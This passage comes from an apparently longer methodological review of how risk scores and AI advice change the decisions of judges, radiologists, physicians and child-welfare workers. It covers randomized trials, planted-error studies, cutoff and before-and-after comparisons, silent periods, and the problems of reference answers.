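The Utah trial allows stronger conclusions about judges than the Dane County trial. Utah judges decided without a hearing, so the PSA couldn't change what lawyers argued, and any change in the decisions came from the judge's own response to it. The researchers also obtained the materials that judges saw, which contained the relevant information, so they could compare people who had to post bail with similar people whom judges released. In Dane County, that comparison could miss what a lawyer said about someone's job or family.

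Much of that information was in the free text of the officers' accounts. Imai and colleagues ran each account through a language model and extracted the model's internal numerical representation of it. They then trained another neural network to reduce this representation to features that predict both the bail decision and the outcome. They adjusted for those features along with age, charges and criminal record.

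Their comparison could still be biased. The network may discard a detail that influenced the judge, a judge may remember a defendant from an earlier case, and the researchers may not know which records each judge looked up. But the assumption that the researchers accounted for everything important is much more plausible here than in Dane County.

With that assumption, Imai and colleagues could evaluate decisions by what would have happened both with and without bail. They compared decisions made with and without the PSA, using many sets of weights for the harms of bail, new offences and unnecessary detention. When they gave more weight to the harm of bail, showing the PSA was better across a wider range of the other weights. We would expect this where the PSA made judges more lenient.

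### Applying the results to other courts

The standard error of 2.0 points in Dane County reflects chance differences between cases, but not differences between commissioners. If the true effect on agreement varied among commissioners with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 5.6-point rise would have a standard error of √(2² + 5²), or 5.4 points, as an estimate for the average commissioner. More cases from the same commissioner could not reduce that standard error below 5 points, but spreading the original cases among 25 commissioners would reduce it to about √(2² + 5²/25), or 2.2 points.

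Learning may also have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Hanson thought that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in cases without a printout. If he guessed the recommendation in a third of those cases and responded as he would have to the printout, an effect of 8.4 points would appear as 5.6. This spillover should raise agreement in the control group over time. Researchers could look for such a rise across the 30 months, although other county reforms might also have changed how the commissioner decided.

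The effect also depends on how a court's existing decisions compare with the PSA recommendations. A county can check this before adopting the PSA by calculating the recommendations for past cases. If its judges are much stricter than the recommendations, as in Utah, the PSA is more likely to increase releases. If they are stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, the average release rate may hardly change. The comparison can't show how many decisions would change, since that depends on how judges and lawyers respond.

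Results from more courts would help separate the effect of the PSA from the habits of one courtroom. A research plan on Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa politics website, describes a similar trial in Polk and Linn counties, with two years of randomization and two years of follow-up. Griffin and colleagues also planned to test their two explanations in other places. Dane County planned to provide the PSA for all defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, before the researchers had the trial's final results. It would then no longer have a randomized group of unaided decisions for comparison.

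## Experiments with clinicians that vary access to AI input

Researchers who give clinicians old scans or written cases can have experts supply the right answer to every case, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes in bail studies. To measure the errors the advice causes, researchers also need decisions made without it, which some of the best-known studies of wrong advice did not record.

### The chest X-ray experiment

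In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to show how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In some readings they also saw an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray.

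The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. A finding counted as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%.

The experiment combined three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Cases each | Readings with and without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Each case once, half of them with the AI |
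| 2 | 33 | 60 | Each case four times, with and without the AI and the history, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | All cases without the AI, then all of them again with it |

Design 1 is a trial that randomizes cases, design 2 is a crossover, and design 3 resembles a two-stage design.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists towards them. The average gap between a radiologist's probability and the AI's was about 21 percentage points without the AI, and seeing the predictions shrank that gap by 18%. But the radiologists came no closer to the experts' reference answer. They were 22.6 points from it on average without the AI or the history, and adding the AI changed this by +0.3 points (standard error 0.4). Adding the history instead brought them 0.9 points closer. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so they could have gained from it.

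The average combines opposite effects. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, seeing its prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the experts'. When the prediction was uncertain, with a probability in the middle of the range, seeing it moved their assessments further from the experts' and led to more wrong recommendations.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI improved radiologists' answers when they had been unsure without it and worsened them when they had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this pattern could arise because radiologists read the same case differently on different occasions, and answers that were right partly by luck tend to be worse the second time. Design 2 includes two unaided readings of each case, one with the history and one without, so researchers could use one to sort the cases and the other as the baseline.

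In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how the effect depends on the AI's accuracy. They used data from 140 of the radiologists on all 15 findings that the AI predicted. Error here is the distance, in percentage points, from the experts' average probability.

| AI's error | Change in radiologists' error when they saw the AI |
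|---|---|
| Under 20 points | −0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | +1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | +3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | +6.6 |
| Over 80 | +16.8 |

The last row is based on only 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in the first, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 24 points. The effect also depended on the direction of the AI's error. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, but predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7. This may be because the radiologists' own probabilities were often too high, so even an inaccurate low prediction moved them in the right direction.

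### Why the radiologists did not gain

More information can't make decisions worse on average if people use it perfectly. To find out what the radiologists did wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI).

For an ideal radiologist, b and d would both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. The researchers call this automation neglect.

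Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 20% likely, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by nine. The ideal answer is then 69%, but the fitted model predicts that the radiologist will answer only 34%.

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI did harm, because a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. In the model that fits best, radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, this is evidence that the finding is present, and the model predicts that a radiologist who had said 10% would go up to about 15%. But if the AI's prediction is based on a faint shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed, it adds no information and the answer should stay at 10%. Treating the two as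 independent would explain why the AI did harm when its predictions were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They reached this conclusion by comparing how the three arrangements performed, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

The estimate of underweighting is less certain. When the researchers first adjusted the radiologists' probabilities to match how often findings were present, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the radiologists appeared to weight the AI's evidence almost as heavily as their own judgement. This version of the model fitted poorly, but the model in which radiologists treat the two readings as independent still fitted better than the alternatives.

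Another experiment casts doubt on the formula itself. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation and asked them to revise their estimates. Participants revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident answer, whereas a formula of this type predicts the largest revisions from people who are unsure. Two other formulas predicted the revisions better. However, the participants were not clinicians, and the AI told them only which answer was more likely, without giving a probability.

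### Whether the three designs agree

The experiment used the same AI and cases in all three designs, so it offers a rare check on whether the choice of design changes the result. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect differed between designs or sessions, whether measured by how far the radiologists' answers were from the AI's (p = 0.61) or from the reference answer (p = 0.92).

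In design 3, where radiologists had already given an answer, the AI moved them about 4.6 points closer to its predictions, compared with 4.0 points in design 1. The true effect in design 3 could be anywhere from 30% smaller to 60% larger than in design 1. That range excludes a difference as large as the one in the veterinary X-ray study, where advice appeared to have four times the effect when it was shown from the start. The chest radiologists read every case before returning to any of them, so they may have felt less committed to their first answers.

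The researchers also looked for carry-over and found that, in design 2, showing the AI's prediction in one session had no visible effect on how close radiologists' assessments were to its prediction in the next. A stricter check uses only each radiologist's first condition in designs 1 and 2, before any switch. It also gives a shift of 4.0 points, but with a standard error of 1.3 instead of 0.3, because it uses far fewer readings and compares different radiologists.

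Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists by turning each probability into a yes or a no and counting how often it matched the experts' answer. Across the 15 findings, accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Both figures are high because most of the findings are rare, so "absent" is usually right. The gain of half a percentage point is consistent with the conclusion that the AI helped little on average.

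### Which radiologists benefit

Yu and colleagues found that the AI's effect varied considerably between radiologists. Averaged over all findings, it ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in one radiologist's error to a 1.3-point increase in another's. Without the AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not significantly predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI, whether considered separately or together. Radiologists who were less accurate without the AI did not reliably gain more from it.

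Yu and colleagues found no significant association between radiologists' unaided skill and the benefit they got from AI when skill was measured on one set of cases and benefit on another. When both were measured on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about a third of a point to the AI's benefit. This is regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to read a case badly without the AI will probably do better on the next reading, and the improvement looks like an effect of the AI.

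Martin also separated the cases but reached a more complicated answer. He measured each radiologist's calibration, meaning how close their average confidence was to their accuracy. For each trait, the table shows how many percentage points more or less accuracy radiologists gained from the AI if they scored one standard deviation higher on that trait and the same on the other.

| | Higher unaided accuracy | Better calibration |
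|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | −0.75 | +0.48 |
| Design 2 | −0.41 | +0.15 |
| Design 3 | −0.70 | +0.81 |
| All designs | −0.69 | +0.49 |

The signs agree across designs, but the association with calibration is statistically significant only in design 3 and in the combined data. In design 3, the AI's effect can't be separated from the effect of a second look, and well-calibrated radiologists may know which answers to revise even without AI. In the combined data, neither trait alone significantly predicted the benefit, so a hospital that measured only one would have little basis for deciding who should get the AI.

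### Studies that plant wrong advice

The AI in the chest X-ray experiment made its own mistakes. Other researchers plant errors, so that they have enough wrong advice to study.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) also recorded unaided decisions. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians first judged two written cases without AI, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then saw predictions from a standard AI on three cases and from a deliberately biased AI on three others. One bias was to diagnose pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or older.

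The standard AI raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased AI lowered it by 11.3. If the cases were equally difficult, clinicians gave 15% fewer correct answers with the biased AI than they would have without it. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction did not significantly reduce the harm.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after showing them suggestions presented as coming from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all right so that the radiologists would trust them, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

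Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study has no unaided baseline. It measures how often radiologists agreed with wrong suggestions, but not how often those suggestions caused their errors. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 80% of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly on their own, the suggestions changed at least 75% of those correct grades to incorrect ones. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, the minimum is about 50%. The drop in accuracy from 79.7% with right suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones also includes any help from the right suggestions.

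Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, show that such a drop can be misleading. They had 69 physicians diagnose 12 chest X-rays each, some with an AI's diagnosis and some without.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 45% | 24% | 21 points |
| Accuracy with the AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 37 points |

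With the AI, physicians were 37 points less accurate on X-rays it got wrong than on those it got right. Without the AI, the gap was 21 points, because the X-rays it got wrong were also harder for people. The paper takes the difference as a sign that physicians trusted the AI too much, but their accuracy on the X-rays it got wrong was about the same with or without it. The standard errors are around 7 points, so wrong advice could still have done substantial harm. The evidence is clearer that correct advice fixed at least 35% of errors (19 ÷ 55).

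The brain scan study described earlier, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings of the same scans with and without the AI's false alarms. The table shows how often readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating.

| Readers | Without the AI | With a false alarm | Net share of lowest ratings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 63% |
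| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 22% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0% |

Each row contains only three readers, and raising a rating by one step may not change how a doctor treats the patient. Still, the pattern suggests that experience protects readers from false alarms. This can be consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that experience doesn't predict the AI's overall benefit, because experienced readers may reject more wrong advice but also make fewer errors that right advice could fix.

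### Advice from language models

Large language models can give physicians a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it, which could make wrong advice more persuasive. Measuring this effect requires both unaided decisions and separate results for right and wrong advice, and studies with physicians often lack one or the other. For example, the trial by Everett and colleagues recorded first answers but did not split its results by whether GPT-4 was right.

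In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images with risk estimates and interpretations from a language model, some of which were deliberately wrong. The study counted any response that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so its automation bias rate measures agreement with errors.

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a January 2021 trial that used an older kind of AI, but its design would suit language models. In the trial, 22 physicians read 16 case descriptions, and a randomly chosen half of the physicians also saw the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The list omitted the right diagnosis in eight cases. The AI produced its lists in advance, so researchers know whether it was right on each case, even for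 the physicians who didn't see the lists.

The trial was too small to measure induced errors well. Each group made 88 diagnoses on the cases where the list was wrong. Even if these diagnoses had been independent, the trial could have reliably detected only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

The scoring in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* could also hide some harm. Physicians could write down three diagnoses and were scored as correct if any of them was right. Wrong advice that moved the right diagnosis from first place to third would therefore not count as an induced error, though it might delay treatment.

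### When the reference answer may be wrong

All these results depend on which answer researchers treat as correct. Many conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and doctors use the tests that do exist mainly on patients they already suspect of being ill. An expert panel can give an answer for every patient but may be wrong.

If the reference answer is wrong on a random 10% of the thousand decisions in the running example, the AI appears to be wrong in 260 cases instead of 200, although it is right in 80 of those 260. When people follow the AI's correct advice in those 80 cases, the study records induced errors. The measured gain in accuracy falls from 5 points to 4.

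The problem is worse for a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reference is still wrong on 10% of cases, about two-thirds of the AI's apparent errors are errors in the reference. A study could then conclude that clinicians trust the AI too much when they are right to accept its advice.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with several reference answers. The table shows how the AI changed the radiologists' average distance from each answer when they had no clinical history.

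| Reference answer | Change with the AI | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, as a yes or no | +0.3 points | 0.4 |
| Expert panel, as an average probability | −0.6 points | 0.3 |
| Expert panel, clear cases only | +0.7 points | 0.4 |
| Other participants who had the history | +0.8 points | 0.4 |
| Other participants who had only the X-ray | +1.9 points | 0.4 |

None of these references shows a large benefit from AI input, which supports the main conclusion. But the choice of reference affects whether the AI appears slightly helpful or slightly harmful, and how it compares with the radiologists. The AI beat 78% of them when judged by the expert panel's answers, but only 43% to 48% when judged by the other participants' answers.

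A reference built from unaided radiologists' answers favours people who decide without AI, because mistakes that radiologists share become right answers. If the AI corrects one of those mistakes, the AI appears to have caused an error. The expert panel also worked without the AI, so its answers may be biased in the same way, though less strongly.

### Unusual case mixes and missing consequences

Researchers often include a much higher proportion of patients with disease than clinicians normally see, because a realistic sample would contain too few of them. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of healthy mammograms and mammograms with cancer in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*.

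The share of patients in an experiment who have cancer can change the average induced-error rate, even if clinicians respond to each kind of advice exactly as they would in practice. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of healthy patients and 10% of patients with cancer. Its false alarms turn 10% of clinicians' otherwise correct answers into wrong ones, and its missed cancers turn 40%. If half the patients have cancer and clinicians are equally accurate on both groups without AI, the average rate is 25%. In a screening programme where 6 patients in 1,000 have cancer, nearly all of the AI's errors are false alarms, so the average is about 10%. Researchers should therefore report separate rates for false alarms and missed cancers.

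Clinicians may also respond differently when disease is common. A radiologist who has just seen several cancers may find a false alarm more believable. Frequent AI errors could make false alarms less believable in studies like the one by Solomon and colleagues, where the AI was wrong on a third of the X-rays.

Participants may take less care with old scans because nobody is harmed if they misread one. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants reading without AI matched the expert panel as often as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. This is some evidence that they took normal care with unaided readings, but it doesn't show whether they would have treated AI advice the same way if a mistake could hurt a patient or lead to a lawsuit.

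Agarwal and colleagues also offered some participants a chance to win $120 for accurate answers, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy. The AI moved radiologists' answers closer to its predictions in readings without a clinical history, by 5.4 points if they could win the bonus and 3.3 points if they couldn't. This difference could mean that people rely more on AI when accuracy matters to them, but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on closeness to the AI was not significant (p = 0.17).

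### An electrocardiogram trial in ordinary care

A trial with real patients has an ordinary case mix and real consequences, but the right answer is again unknown for many patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiograms for Identification of Patients with Low Ejection Fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) tested software that checks a routine recording of the heart's electrical activity for signs that the heart is pumping weakly. The software analysed recordings from 22,641 patients, but only a randomly chosen half of 120 primary-care teams saw the results. Doctors can confirm the condition with an ultrasound scan of the heart.

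The software flagged about 6% of patients. The next table shows what happened to them within 90 days.

| Flagged patients | Result hidden | Result shown |
|---|---|---|
| Had an ultrasound scan | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart | 14.5% | 19.5% |

Showing the flag accounted for only 11.5 of the 49.6 percentage points, or 23% of the scans. If showing the flag never discouraged a scan, it led to a scan for 19% of the patients who would otherwise not have had one.

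The additional scans found the condition about as often as the others. If every additional diagnosis came from an additional scan, 43% of the additional scans detected it (5.0 ÷ 11.5), compared with 38% of scans in the group whose results were hidden.

The correction rate is much less certain, because nobody knows how many unscanned patients had the condition. In the group with hidden results, doctors must have missed it in at least 5 of every 100 flagged patients, since the other group had 5 more diagnoses per 100, but they could have missed it in as many as 55. The flag therefore corrected between 9% (5 of 55) and 100% (5 of 5) of the missed diagnoses. Researchers could narrow this range by offering scans to a random sample of the flagged patients whose doctors had not ordered one.

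## Estimating influence from court, hospital and agency records

Most courts and hospitals that adopt AI advice never randomize who sees it. Researchers can still estimate its influence from ordinary records if some decision-makers received no advice, or different advice, for reasons unrelated to the case.

| Source of the baseline | Comparison | What has to be true | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
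| Introduction of the advice | Change after the introduction, minus the change in a group that never got the advice | Both groups would otherwise have changed equally | The two groups moved in parallel beforehand |
| A cutoff | Cases just on either side of the score at which the recommendation changes | These cases differ only in the recommendation | Case numbers and characteristics don't jump at the cutoff |
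| A silent period | Agreement with hidden advice, then with visible advice | Cases and unaided habits stay the same | Agreement wasn't already drifting while the advice was hidden |
| Errors in displayed scores | Cases with the same correct score but different displayed scores | The errors are unrelated to how staff would have decided | The same errors, applied to records from before the tool, make no difference |

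### Before and after Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky judges set bail by phone within a day of an arrest, after a court officer describes the defendant. In early 2011 the officer could also mention a risk level, based on a checklist worth up to 24 points. A law that took effect that June added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they can serve as a comparison group.

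Megan Stevenson studied the effects of the whole reform in 2018. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tried to isolate the recommendation's effect using about 131,000 cases. Before the reform, judges required no money from 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, this share rose by 15 percentage points more than it did for high-risk defendants. Judges therefore made the recommended decision in roughly 46% of these cases, but would have made about two-thirds of those decisions anyway.

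If the recommendation never made a judge stricter, it changed 15 of every 69 decisions it could have changed, or 22%. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller groups.

| Defendants | No money bail before the law | Increase | Share of possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | 22% |
| Misdemeanour and no risk factors | 66% | 14.6 points | 43% |
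| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 points | 37% |
| Score of 13, the highest moderate score | 18% | 10.1 points | 12% |

Albright describes the effect as relatively larger near the high-risk cutoff, because 10.1 points is a 60% increase on 18%, while 14.8 points is only a 25% increase on 60%. But as a share of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against the recommendation, judges switched to following it three times as often for defendants with a score of 0 as for those with a score of 13.

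The two groups moved in parallel before the law, but the comparison covers less than three months of that period because Kentucky had changed the checklist in March. The law also required police to issue citations instead of arresting people for many minor offences. This could have changed who came before a judge, so Albright left those offences out.

Another change is harder to separate from the effect of the recommendation. The law required judges to consider the risk level, so some may have begun hearing the prediction and the recommendation at the same time. The second row of the table covers defendants with no record and a minor charge. A judge hardly needs a risk score to see that they are low-risk, yet the increase was just as large for them, which suggests that the recommendation itself had an effect.

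Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this, but judges may also have been deferring to the legislature, which had written the recommendation into law and required them to give a reason for departing from it. A software company's recommendation might carry less weight.

Albright also cites research on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the government's risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the predictions.

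### Cutoffs in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky's law also created a cutoff. Defendants with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their predicted risk was nearly the same. After the law, scoring just below the cutoff raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 12.7 percentage points.

At the same score, the officer's description of the defendant also changed from "high" to "moderate" risk, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction fell from about 60% to 40%. Both differences existed before the law, when the jump at the cutoff was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier jump from the one after the law leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

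This subtracts too little if some judges didn't hear the risk level before the law. To estimate how often they heard it, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Before the law, 18% of defendants at a score of 13 avoided money bail, so the recommendation could have changed decisions only for the other 82%. It changed 6% to 8% of those decisions.

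The cutoff estimate is lower than the 12% from the before-and-after comparison for the same score. The cutoff method fits a trend through neighbouring scores, and its estimate is noisy because there are only a few weeks of data from before the law. The range of 4.6 to 6.2 points leaves out this sampling error, so it understates the uncertainty.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) used both methods to study sentencing in Virginia. In July 2002, courts across the state began giving risk scores to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state set a cutoff meant to pick out the quarter with the lowest risk. For this group, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended diversion, meaning probation or a lighter sentence than the guidelines suggested.

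Defendants who just qualified for this recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges diverted fewer than half of all defendants with the recommendation. That share is how often judges agreed with the advice, and the advice may have caused only a small part of the agreement. If judges diverted 45% of the people near the cutoff who had the recommendation, and would have diverted 39% of them without it, the recommendation caused 13% of the diversions.

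Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after 2002 and found no net effect on how many people went to jail or prison, or for how long. Sentences had become shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, and these changes cancelled out, as opposite changes did in Dane County. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the published version (2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

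Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders shows why people below a cutoff may not be an unaided comparison group. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence, and defendants just above the cutoff got sentences 34% longer than those just below. A low score added no recommendation, yet average sentences fell after the state introduced the tool, apparently because judges took the absence of a warning as permission to be lenient. The 34% is therefore the difference between two kinds of advice, and can't show how judges would have sentenced either group without the tool.

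Cutoffs can also fail if staff influence the scores. In Virginia, probation officers or prosecutors filled in the worksheets, and about 30% of apparently eligible defendants never got a nonviolent risk score. Someone who wanted a lenient sentence could resolve a doubtful answer in the defendant's favour. Researchers can check for this by looking for an unusually large number of cases just inside the cutoff. Prosecutors also saw the result during plea bargaining, so the estimates measure the combined response of everyone handling the case, not only the judge's.

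Clinical software often has similar cutoffs, such as the 60% confidence threshold used earlier to estimate how strongly a flag influenced veterinary radiologists. A hospital could compare the treatment of patients just above and just below the score that triggers a sepsis alarm. But if the alarm also orders a blood test automatically, the difference in treatment would include the effect of the test result. And if nurses can see the score, their decisions about patients just below the cutoff aren't unaided.

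### Running the model silently

A hospital can run new software for several months before letting staff see its results. Researchers then have a record of the software's advice on decisions that staff made without seeing it, similar to the control arm of the electrocardiogram trial.

Because the silent period comes first, a change that was already under way can look like an effect of the alarm. Suppose nurses call a doctor for 40% of patients above the alarm level during the silent period and 55% after the alarm goes live. Of every 100 such patients, 60 would have gone without a call, and the alarm seems to have prompted calls for 15 of them, or 25%. But if the call rate was already rising by one percentage point a month, and the midpoints of the two periods are six months apart, nurses would have called for 46% anyway. The alarm then prompted calls for 9 of the remaining 54 patients, or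 17%.

Researchers should count only the first time each patient's score reaches the alarm level. A doctor who responds to the first alarm may order tests or start treatment, and these change the patient's later scores. After that, patients with high scores in the live period are no longer comparable with those in the silent period. The software version also has to be the same in both periods.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, made a similar comparison without waiting for a later period. They studied how teams in a county in the western United States decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a technical limitation, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The researchers compared the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon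 decisions, so a constant difference between the sessions wouldn't distort the result.

In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to assign more of the accepted cases to a less intrusive kind of inquiry. The effects were small, didn't extend to higher-risk reports, and faded after the first months. These are the effects of having the score available. If teams looked at it in only half of the morning cases, the effect of looking at it would be twice as large.

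Haim and Vaithianathan attribute the fading to routine and to workers' discretion. Spillover could also explain it if staff used what they had learned from the morning scores in the afternoon sessions. Comparing afternoon decisions by staff who often worked mornings with those by staff who rarely did could help distinguish these explanations.

### When the displayed score is wrong

When advice contains accidental errors, researchers can compare how people respond to different advice on similar cases. This method predates modern AI. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations accidentally set too high or too low affected the sentences.

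De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a fault in a child-welfare tool. The tool gave call workers a score to help them decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending a social worker to visit the family. The fault sometimes made the displayed score higher or lower than the correct one. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the fault lay in data on the family's earlier contact with child services, and that workers could look up the correct information.

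Workers were more likely to screen in a case if its displayed score was too low. This shows that they noticed something the score did not reflect, but it does not show that they ignored the score.

| Correct score | Displayed score | Screened in |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 60% |
| 15 | 8 | 50% |
| 8 | 8 | 30% |

The correct score is the same in the first two rows, and displaying a wrong score lowers the screen-in rate by 10 percentage points. Only this comparison measures the tool's influence on workers. In the last two rows the displayed score is the same, but workers screen in 20 percentage points more of the cases that deserved a higher one, so they catch many of the tool's mistakes even though it still influences them.

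The comparison also requires that cases with the error be similar to cases without it. A fault in data on earlier contact could be more common for families with long histories, whom workers might treat differently regardless of the score. Researchers can test for this by applying the fault to records from before the tool existed. If workers already screened in the families whose scores the fault would have changed at a different rate from others with the same correct score, the later difference isn't all due to the displayed score.

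De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that a smaller share of visits led to no service after the tool arrived. The agency opened a case for 21% of the families it investigated, up from 18%, and another 23% already had an open case, up from 19%. It also opened a case for more than half of the screened-in referrals whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher. This suggests that workers had good reasons for distrusting those scores.

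The before-and-after figures are weaker evidence about the tool because they have no comparison group that the tool didn't affect. They also cover only families whom workers chose to investigate, so they can't show whether the tool led workers to miss other families.

### What overrides show about judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) asked whether judges improve on a bail algorithm when they override it. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and most did no better than they would have by overriding at random. According to the 2023 working paper, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

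When a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant and detains them, no one can observe whether the defendant would have been rearrested. This is the selective labels problem. It helps if the court assigns cases to judges roughly by chance, because lenient and strict judges then see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 cases. The strict one releases 600 defendants, of whom 120 are rearrested, and the lenient one releases 800, of whom 180 are rearrested. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the 200 extra releases led to about 60 rearrests, so about 30% of the defendants whom only the strict judge would detain are rearrested when released.

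This reasoning fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous, since the lenient judge might then detain people whom the strict one would release. Researchers can check that the judges' caseloads look similar in the records, but checking that the judges rank defendants in the same order is harder.

Even a perfect measure of override quality wouldn't show how much a judge relied on an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants. One judge never reads the recommendations and releases 40 of the defendants. Another would have released 70 unaided, but changes her mind about 30 after seeing the recommendations and releases the same 40 people as the first judge. Both made 40 overrides of the same quality, but only the second judge relied on the algorithm.

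Random assignment of cases to judges would help more directly if some judges had the score and others didn't, or if they got it at different times. Each judge's cases would be a fair sample of the court's, so a change in decisions when a judge gained access would be easier to attribute to the score. Researchers can also estimate each judge's response at a cutoff, as Stevenson and Doleac did to find the Virginia judges whom the recommendation influenced most. With few cases per judge, though, some of the judges who appear most responsive will rank that high by luck.

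Judges may also override a score for reasons other than predicted risk. Virginia's judges were often lenient with young defendants despite high scores, in keeping with a tradition of treating youth as a mitigating factor. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that full compliance would have raised it by 15. If a judge overrides a score because he thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance, the decision may look poor on a measure that counts only reoffending.

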